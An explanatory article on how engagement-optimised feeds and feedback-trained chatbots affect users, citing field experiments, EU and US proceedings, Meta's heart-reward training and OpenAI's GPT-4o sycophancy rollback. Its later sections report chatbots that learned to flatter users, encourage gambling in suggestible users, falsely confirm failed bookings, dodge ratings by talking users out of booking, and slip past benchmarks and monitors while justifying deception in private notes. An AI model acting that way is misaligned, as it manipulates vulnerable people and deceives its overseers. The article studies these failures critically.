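rescaled to length 1, where η (eta) sets how impressionable the person is. If η is 1 and someone's liking for an item starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.76 after one showing and 0.92 after two. Ratings improve even if the site shows everyone the same item and learns nothing.

Manipulation here requires that the system choose an item partly because the resulting change in the person will raise its reward. Correcting for uneven data does not prevent this, and a system that manipulates people could still show them a varied feed.

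Recommenders can make each person's choices more varied while making the population's choices more alike. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) reports this pattern for two shopping algorithms, which increased the variety of what individuals bought but concentrated total sales on fewer products. In contrast, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Netflix experiment with 8.5 million users, better recommendations increased total viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure. This result concerns which titles people watched, and their underlying tastes may not have changed.

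### Evidence from real users

The clearest field evidence of changed opinions comes from X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, researchers randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, nearly 5,000 people took part, and those with the algorithmic feed were also more likely to follow conservative accounts.

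An earlier experiment switched off the algorithmic feed on Meta's platforms and found no political effects. Gauthier and colleagues present their study as a way to help explain this result. The two findings may be compatible, because if an algorithm leads someone to follow new accounts, those accounts stay in the person's feed after the algorithm is switched off. Switching it off therefore might not reverse the effects of switching it on. The studies also covered different platforms and years.

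A null result also doesn't rule out a small effect. An experiment that compares two groups of 2,500 people has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.08 standard deviations. On an evenly divided question, a shift that size would move about 3 people in 100 from one side to the other.

The X result is strong evidence that a feed can change political opinions, because random assignment rules out conservatives' preference for the algorithm as the explanation. It doesn't show that the change benefited X's system or that the system selected posts to cause it. A feed that favoured conservative posts for any reason, including their popularity, could have had the same effect.

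Other experiments have found lasting changes in behaviour that came at least partly from the recommender. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform's "sleep reminder" campaign, which was meant to reduce late-night use. The campaign increased late-night engagement by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. The algorithm had updated itself on the new user data the campaign produced, in a way that reinforced late-night viewing. Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign had in effect retrained the algorithm, though an analyst who looked only at usage might have concluded that the reminders had changed users' tastes.

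The same confusion affects Google's method for measuring what users learn, which compares people who have had a new version for months with people who see it for one day. On a personalised site, the two groups see different pages even on that day, because the recommender uses each person's history, and months with the new version have changed the first group's. Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023) show that this biases the estimate, and propose experiments that also vary the personalisation.

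Suppose the long-exposed group clicks on 8% of recommended videos and the newcomers click on 5%. For one day, the operator could base both groups' recommendations only on what they watched before the experiment. If the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1, about 2 points came from what the recommender had learned about people and about 1 from changes in the people themselves.

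## Engagement compared with what users say they want, since 2018

Measuring how much a feed has changed people doesn't show whether they are better off with it. In January 2018 Facebook tried to account for users' wellbeing in its ranking, announcing that its News Feed would favour *meaningful social interactions*, such as conversations between friends and relatives, over passive reading and watching. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. Six years earlier, YouTube had switched from ranking by clicks to ranking by viewing time. Facebook was willing to lose some viewing time to gain comments, which are also a form of engagement.

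In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published the weights Facebook had given to different interactions when ranking posts, drawing on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had leaked. In an early version, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30, whether it was friendly or insulting. If Facebook expected a holiday photo to get 40 likes and 2 substantial comments, the photo would score 100. A post about a parking dispute that was expected to get 5 likes, 10 angry faces and 6 substantial comments would score 235.

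According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula rewarded. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards negative posts because of the change. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. The Washington Post reported a month later that Facebook had cut the weight of the angry-face reaction in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were no less active on the site.

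Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed. An engineering executive added that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team working on this. The reply about partisan divisions is reasonable, if limited, because nobody had shown that the formula caused them. The memos are also only a selection, and a political party that had turned negative had a motive to blame the algorithm. The result for the angry face is more informative because it concerns a single weight, and it suggests that this weight had brought Facebook very little benefit.

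### Two selves, one user

Facebook had a commercial interest in comments, but *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform run only to make its users happy could make much the same mistake. The paper compares such a platform to a party host who sees that the guests have emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it to please them, when some of them were hoping he would take it away.

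Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. With probability p, an item appeals to it and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

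A session therefore has two parts. The user first watches 1/(1 − q) items on average that the reflective self wants, and then p/(1 − p) more because the impulsive self won't stop. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. The table shows two changes to an invented feed where v is 3 and W is 1.

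| | Original feed | Content that stays interesting for longer | More moreish content |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| p | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Items the user wants | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Further items | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Session length | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Value to the user | 9 | 15 | 6 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 6 items to 9, so both would pass an A/B test on session length, but one raises the value of the visit by two-thirds and the other cuts it by a third.

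If the platform keeps making the content more moreish, sessions grow to 15 items, at which point a visit is worth nothing. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, so if sessions grow any longer, the user stays away. The operator would see engagement rise steadily and then a heavy user delete the app. Return visits carry information about value that session length lacks, but in this model only when the user quits.

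Some moreishness can be good for people. Suppose more moreish items are also somewhat more enjoyable, so that v is 3 + 0.8p, with q still at 0.8. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the value of a visit rises from 10 to 11. At p = 0.8 the value falls to 9.2, although the session grows from 6 items at p = 0.5 to 9. In this example, an operator that banned everything with impulsive appeal would leave its users slightly worse off than one that allowed a moderate amount.

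The model equates the user's real interest with the reflective self's view, which is debatable, since someone who claims to prefer lectures to comedy may not enjoy an evening of lectures. The model also treats all items as random draws from the same source, so the feed doesn't adapt during a session. It does show that session length alone can't distinguish the two changes in the table, however many sessions the operator records. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of other data could let an operator learn to tell them apart.

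### When users act in their own interest

Engagement can be a poor guide even if nobody acts on impulse, because it counts a mild preference the same as a strong one. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that recommends two items at a time. Users choose whichever they prefer, or neither. Everyone moderately likes popular items. Most people dislike niche items, but a small minority value them very highly, and the platform doesn't know in advance who is in that minority.

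If the minority who prefer niche items is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always showing everyone two popular items, so it never finds out who would have loved the niche ones. Besbes and colleagues propose showing each person one popular item and one niche item at first, then switching to two popular items if their choices suggest that they are in the majority. People who aren't interested in the niche item can still choose the popular one, so the experiment reduces engagement only slightly.

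The amount of engagement lost by showing one item of each type depends on how far ahead the platform optimizes. If it optimizes only for the current choice, engagement falls by 10.6% and value to users rises by 29.3%. If it discounts each later choice by a further 1%, effectively looking about a hundred choices ahead, engagement falls by only 0.12% and value rises by 53.4%. As the platform gives later choices more weight, the policy approaches the best possible result on both measures, even though it learns only from what people choose and never measures value directly.

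The 53% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If 1 user in 100 belongs to the minority, each of them values niche items at 99 and popular items at 1 in the model, so nearly all of the extra value goes to those few people. The researchers also simulated a wider range of tastes that the platform didn't know beforehand. In many of these simulations, showing a mixture still gave users much more value for a very small loss of engagement. But users in this model always pick what is best for them. On a feed where people keep watching things they regret, learning from their choices would reproduce the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

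### An audit of Twitter's feed

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted what the platform's engagement-trained feed gave them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Around that time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

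The researchers recruited US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them, while an overlay hid the tweets. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets were on both lists. The final dataset has 1,730 sets of answers from 806 people, some of whom took part up to four times. Immorlica and colleagues later used the same answers to test their model of clickbait.

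Both lists depend on whom the person follows, so angry people's choice to follow angry accounts can't easily explain a difference between the lists. This answers a common objection to research on angry feeds. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

| Outcome | Algorithmic list compared with chronological list, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
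| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

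A standard deviation here describes how much people's chronological lists differ from one another. If anger across those lists follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.47 standard deviations would move a person whose list has average anger to about the 68th percentile. Single tweets differ from one another much more than lists of ten do, so a reader comparing one tweet with another might not notice the effect.

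The researchers scored every non-political tweet as zero for partisanship and hostility, so a list can score higher on these measures because it has more political tweets or because those tweets are more partisan or hostile. The results for anger in political tweets don't have this ambiguity, and they are the largest in the study. GPT-4, a language model, also labelled the tweets' tone and politics, and its labels led to similar conclusions.

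Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose to those they would have seen in chronological order, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. For political tweets at least, the algorithm therefore increased time spent while showing users less of what they said they wanted.

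Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithmic list to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The participants were younger than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in the survey), and more of them were Democrats. They also judged every tweet carefully, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The estimates are probably too low, because the chronological list also contained some of the effects of Twitter's algorithm, which had already influenced which accounts people followed and what those accounts posted.

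### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then tested a ranking based on what users said they wanted. For each tweet, participants had said whether they wanted to see more like it. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and built a new list from the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty that each person had judged. Compared with Twitter's own choices, the new list contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness.

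Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The feed people had asked for was therefore more pleasant partly because it showed them less disagreement with their views. Compared with Twitter's list, the new one did not significantly improve how readers felt about either side.

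Earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the reverse for race and religion: ranking by stated preference reduced the advantage of people's own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose, so asking them to reflect doesn't remove the bias. The test was also narrow, because half of the twenty tweets had been chosen for engagement, and there may have been few polite tweets from opponents among them for a reader to approve.

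When several tweets had the same score, the researchers tried breaking the tie by favouring those without hostility towards the other side, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. But it adds a second goal that users had not asked for and that someone at the platform would have to choose.

Users' answers are also a proxy, and they have weaknesses that clicks don't. A three-point scale can't distinguish a tweet someone would be sorry to miss from one they would tolerate. People may give the answer they think reflects well on them, and non-response bias can distort the results. If answers started to decide what millions of people see, campaigners would have as much reason to fake them as they now have to fake likes. The audit supports using stated preferences alongside engagement, at least for political posts,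 but gives little support for using them alone.

### Do such feeds change political attitudes?

The audit measured reactions to individual tweets within minutes. Guess and colleagues (2023) looked for lasting effects in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party didn't change significantly.

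The experiment is strong evidence against a large, quick effect on attitudes from switching one person's feed, because it randomly assigned tens of thousands of people. It is weaker evidence about engagement ranking as a whole. Milli and colleagues point out that if such ranking leads everyone to post angrier material, changing a few people's feeds leaves that material in circulation. Critics also noted in 2024 that, for part of the experiment, Meta's emergency measures reduced misinformation in the normal feed, so the comparison was not with its everyday algorithm.

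A chronological feed also changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a single change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They recruited about 1,250 users of X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign and ran two parallel experiments without X's involvement. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or opposition to democratic norms. It moved these posts down the feed of a random group in one experiment and up in the other.

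On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw less of this material felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more of it felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of the usual change in the United States. Two points is a small change for one person, and ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts or builds up.

These results are compatible with the null result from Meta's platforms. The re-ranking experiments show that hostile posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, and the audit shows that engagement ranking selected more hostile posts on Twitter in 2023. Neither measured how much of Americans' hostility the ranking caused. The experiments on X deliberately changed people's exposure to hostile posts, so their effect isn't necessarily the effect of X's own algorithm.

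### Other signals and the button few people press

Engineers at the platforms know that engagement is an incomplete measure of what users want. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) grew out of a workshop for industry and academic experts and collects what those engineers have learned. It concludes that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back to a platform, and that adding other signals, such as estimates of an item's quality and surveys about individual posts, can bring back more of them. If that is right, even a company that cared only about keeping its users would have reason to use other signals too. But most of the evidence comes from companies' own tests, and companies tend to publish the ones that went well.

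The workshop found less evidence that such changes improve people's lives more broadly. Changing the ranking could affect how often users reported experiences such as harassment, but it seldom changed satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for an ordinary experiment to detect.

Some platforms already use complaints as a signal. The weights Twitter published in spring 2023 gave 13.5 points for a predicted reply, −74 for negative feedback such as asking to see less of something, and −369 for a report. A 1% chance of negative feedback therefore lowers a tweet's score by 0.74 points, slightly more than the 0.675 points that a 5% chance of a reply adds. The penalty is heavy because people rarely complain. Most people who dislike a tweet either scroll past it or raise its score by replying angrily.

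Users can try to steer a feed by choosing what they open. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines how hard this is. In its model, a user's reflective self decides whether to open a video, and her impulsive self decides how long to watch. Suppose a tempting kind of video holds her for 20 minutes, while the kind she would rather see holds her for 5. A platform that maximises viewing time will keep recommending the tempting kind until she opens fewer than one in four of them, when their average viewing time per recommendation falls below 5 minutes. To change the recommendations, she has to skip videos she would have enjoyed to some extent.

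Shirali proves that this benefits only users who look far enough ahead. Others end up serving the algorithm's goal instead of their own. But a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look, provided that the algorithm takes the signal into account. The analysis assumes that the algorithm can infer users' strategies, so it describes a system with that ability and not necessarily any existing one.

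Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use such controls, but that the choices these users make agree well with surveys. How much weight a platform gives the controls has since become a legal question in Europe.

### European proceedings

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to do this. The Commission cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender in its notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook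 and Instagram, again objecting to autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026).

The case closest to reward misspecification followed on 6 November. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission objected that TikTok's feed recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices to see less of something, so pressing "not interested" may not change the feed. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations.

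TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company can now respond formally. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Removing viewing time would be a much bigger change than adding weight to a button. It would remove a signal that mixes the two selves, but it would leave likes and comments, which can also reward the wrong things, as Facebook's experience shows. It would also discard information about the many people who never press anything. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives a reason to distrust viewing time as a sole target, but it doesn't imply that removing viewing time would make a feed serve people better.

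### American trials and settlements

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the plaintiff, a young woman, $6 million. In June a judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). A New Mexico jury had also imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in March after finding that it had put profits ahead of users' safety, as Morris reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

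Most developments since then have been settlements. In August Meta agreed to pay nearly every US state and territory to end lawsuits over harm to teenagers, and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for them. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) puts the total at up to $18 billion, of which $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives $17.1 billion. Florida rejected the deal as too small.

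The second Los Angeles trial began in late October and ended within days, when Snap settled with two teenagers who had already settled with the other companies. The plaintiffs blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for habits that started in childhood. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. Thousands of cases are still pending, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials to begin in March 2027.

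### Legal findings and scientific ones

The Los Angeles verdict concerned two companies' conduct and one woman's injuries. It covered the products as a whole, so it doesn't show that ranking by engagement in particular caused the injuries. The settlements are even weaker evidence, because a company may settle to avoid the risk and publicity of a trial whether or not the claims are true.

The European findings concern a different duty. A platform can break the Digital Services Act by failing to assess a serious risk properly, even if nobody has measured how much harm the risk has caused. The Commission does make factual claims, and the company's records can show whether TikTok's algorithm weights viewing time more heavily than "not interested". It is much harder to establish whether the resulting feed worsens eating disorders or depression, and in how many people.

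Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that rising polarisation and poor mental health among teenagers both stem from algorithms that learn from fast, emotional reactions. This position paper proposes a mechanism but reports no new experiment. Lerman acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental health is still in dispute, although reviews consistently find that people who use digital platforms more tend to have worse mental health. Heavy use could make people unhappy, unhappy people could use the platforms more, or both could be true.

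An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities better than a court case can. If TikTok stopped using viewing time for a random group of adult users and kept using it for the rest, researchers could compare what the two groups saw, how often they pressed "not interested", and how they felt months later. They would need to include people who had left the app and analyze separately those who had been watching videos about body image or sadness, since an average over all users could hide serious harm to a few.

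## Chatbots trained on users' reactions, since 2023

Chatbot users give much the same feedback as people scrolling through a feed. They continue or stop, press a heart or a thumbs-down, and return the next day or don't. A company can train on all of this, but a chatbot also writes the content, so it can produce clickbait itself, whereas a feed relies on creators for it.

In March 2023, Chai Research, which makes companion chatbots, published a paper on training them for engagement. That month, Vice reported that a man had died by suicide after talking with one of the company's chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues suggest in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that the messages Vice published could have resulted from engagement training working against the model's safety training. They add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging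 vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is weak evidence that the training was to blame, because other companies may train on feedback without disclosing it, and people in distress may be more likely to choose a companion app.

### Love reactions at Meta

Meta has published far more detail about its own training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to write messages that users would mark with a heart. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart by pressing and holding a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one.

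The team also considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but chose hearts partly because they were most strongly associated with users returning. Among new users, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

This is weak support for using hearts as a proxy. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts. Even if giving hearts caused people to return, by this estimate Han and colleagues' largest increase in hearts, 28%, would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

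The team trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a message would get a heart. The team then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, Meta's language model. Each version wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, based on expert annotators' judgements. Their weights were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, and only the weight on hearts differed. Meta then compared the three versions in an A/B test.

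| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one, and the reward model attributed these hearts to the farewell rather than to the whole conversation. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

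The goodbyes can't account for much of the gain, though. If they drew hearts at twice the normal rate, two more goodbyes in every hundred messages would raise the total number of hearts by about 2%, compared with the actual rise of 28%. Most of the rest probably came from the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so training with it could change little except the chatbot's manner.

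Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because scores of this kind have no natural zero. In the standard formula for such a reward model, the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The difference of 0.25 between the baseline and aggressive versions gives the baseline's answer about a 56% chance of being preferred, which is a noticeable loss but less alarming than 16% sounds.

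The paper's main evidence for the reward model is a correlation of 0.95, across ten chat models, between a model's average score and the change in hearts it received in an A/B test. Meta had not directly trained these models to earn hearts, so the correlation shows that the score was good for judging models, but not that it would stay good once a model was trained to raise it.

The prediction was fairly accurate. The two trained versions scored 18% and 33% higher than the baseline and received 9.7% and 28% more hearts. Chance could explain why hearts rose less than the scores. But the link between hearts and good answers broke down, and the correlation doesn't measure that link.

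Even the 9.7% increase in hearts is uncertain. At one heart per thousand messages, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts in the baseline group and 1,097 in the moderate one. The published margin of error puts the increase between about 1% and 19%, but it assumes that prompts are independent. Meta assigned versions by user rather than by prompt, and one user can give many hearts, so the true margin is probably wider.

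Han and colleagues judged the moderate version a healthy balance. They suggest that future work reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would allow a goodbye where the user expects one and discourage it elsewhere. They don't report whether people came back more often to either trained version, although they chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to return visits.

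### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

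The update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while newer signals that reflect what users like give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the newer signals have a total weight of w, the frank answer scores higher as long as

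0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

which is true when w is below one third. A change that gives 15% of the weight to such a signal passes its test, because frank answers still win by 0.76 to 0.65. Three such changes, each tested separately, all pass. Together they bring w to 45%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.67.

Before release, the combined update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they mentioned its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and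 decided to launch the update.

The A/B test was a weak check on this change. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them, even if its advice has not improved.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Going back was relatively easy because OpenAI updated the model in separate releases, five major ones in about a year, whereas a system that learned continuously would have had no obvious last good version to restore.

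Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to early versions, and announce even subtle updates.

All of this comes from the company's own account, published a week after the launch, which contains no figures and doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. The episode is therefore good evidence that approval in a short test can hide sycophancy, but only moderate evidence that training on the thumbs signal caused it.

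### Simulated users who reward bad advice

GPT-4o's sycophancy was easy to notice because so many people used the model. The year before, Williams and colleagues had studied a case that is harder to notice, in which a model misbehaves only with the users who reward it for doing so.

In the training loop, a chatbot talks to a second language model, which plays each user and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The chatbot trains on both groups, and the next round starts with the updated version, so the data are always on-policy. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this feedback because it needs only separate examples of good and bad answers, whereas many other methods need people to compare two answers to the same prompt.

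The researchers built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in all:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
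| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The starting model, a small version of Llama 3, had already received safety training and behaved well in almost all of these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one over three times as large.

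At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would value an honest answer about their gambling. The researchers therefore made only some users suggestible, meaning they gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others preferred good advice. Even when only 2% of users were suggestible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

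Even a small group of users can have this effect. Suppose 98% of users rate good advice 8 and encouragement 2, while the other 2%, who are suggestible, rate them 3 and 9. Giving everyone good advice earns an average rating of 7.90, and encouraging everyone earns 2.14. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart, and gives each the response it rates higher, earns 8.02. That is only 0.12 points more than giving everyone good advice, but training still favors it because the ratings from the other 98% don't fall.

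The way the researchers selected training examples may also have contributed. If they pooled all conversations and chose the top sixteenth, as their published algorithm suggests, a group making up 2% of users could supply up to a third of the positive examples.

In the main experiment, the chatbot was given a short profile of each user, and the profiles of suggestible users described them as gullible or overdependent. Because this made them easy to identify, the researchers tried other cues with an even mix of suggestible and other users. When the only cue was whether the user's favourite colour was red or blue, the chatbot learned to target suggestible users even faster. When the opening situations were identical, it could identify suggestible users only from the conversation itself, and it made many mistakes. About 75% of its conversations with suggestible users were harmful, as were 20%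 of those with everyone else.

### Tests that missed it and remedies that backfired

Standard tests mostly failed to detect these chatbots' bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and training often made no difference to the scores, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users were suggestible, training made no difference at all. A general benchmark doesn't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find only two suggestible users, and might dismiss two bad answers as flukes.

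Mixing ordinary safety training into each round barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the added training had worked.

The researchers also had another language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In therapy talk and politics, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. A user would soon discover a false confirmation, but might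 never suspect that the remark about the weather was a way of avoiding a bad rating.

When the researchers let a chatbot from the therapy setting write private notes before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice in them as being for the user's own good. Sometimes it also expressed a willingness to deceive the user for that purpose. A monitor reading the notes for openly bad intentions would rarely have found any. Researchers disagree about how far such notes reflect what produces a model's answer, so they are weak evidence of either good or bad motives.

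### What simulated users leave out

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and wrote the simulated users' instructions so that bad behaviour could earn high ratings. The booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, users who went ahead with something harmful had a good experience and gave higher ratings, which the researchers call unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and don't claim to know how often it would.

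Real feedback is also much sparser than in the simulation, where every conversation was rated. Meta's users gave a heart to one message in a thousand. If 2% of users were suggestible and reacted as often as everyone else, a million messages would produce 1,000 hearts, only 20 of them from suggestible users. A small company's model might learn nothing from 20 hearts. A company with a billion messages would get 20,000 from such users, and the hostile-ratings experiments with small open models suggest that the absolute number of ratings can matter more than their share.

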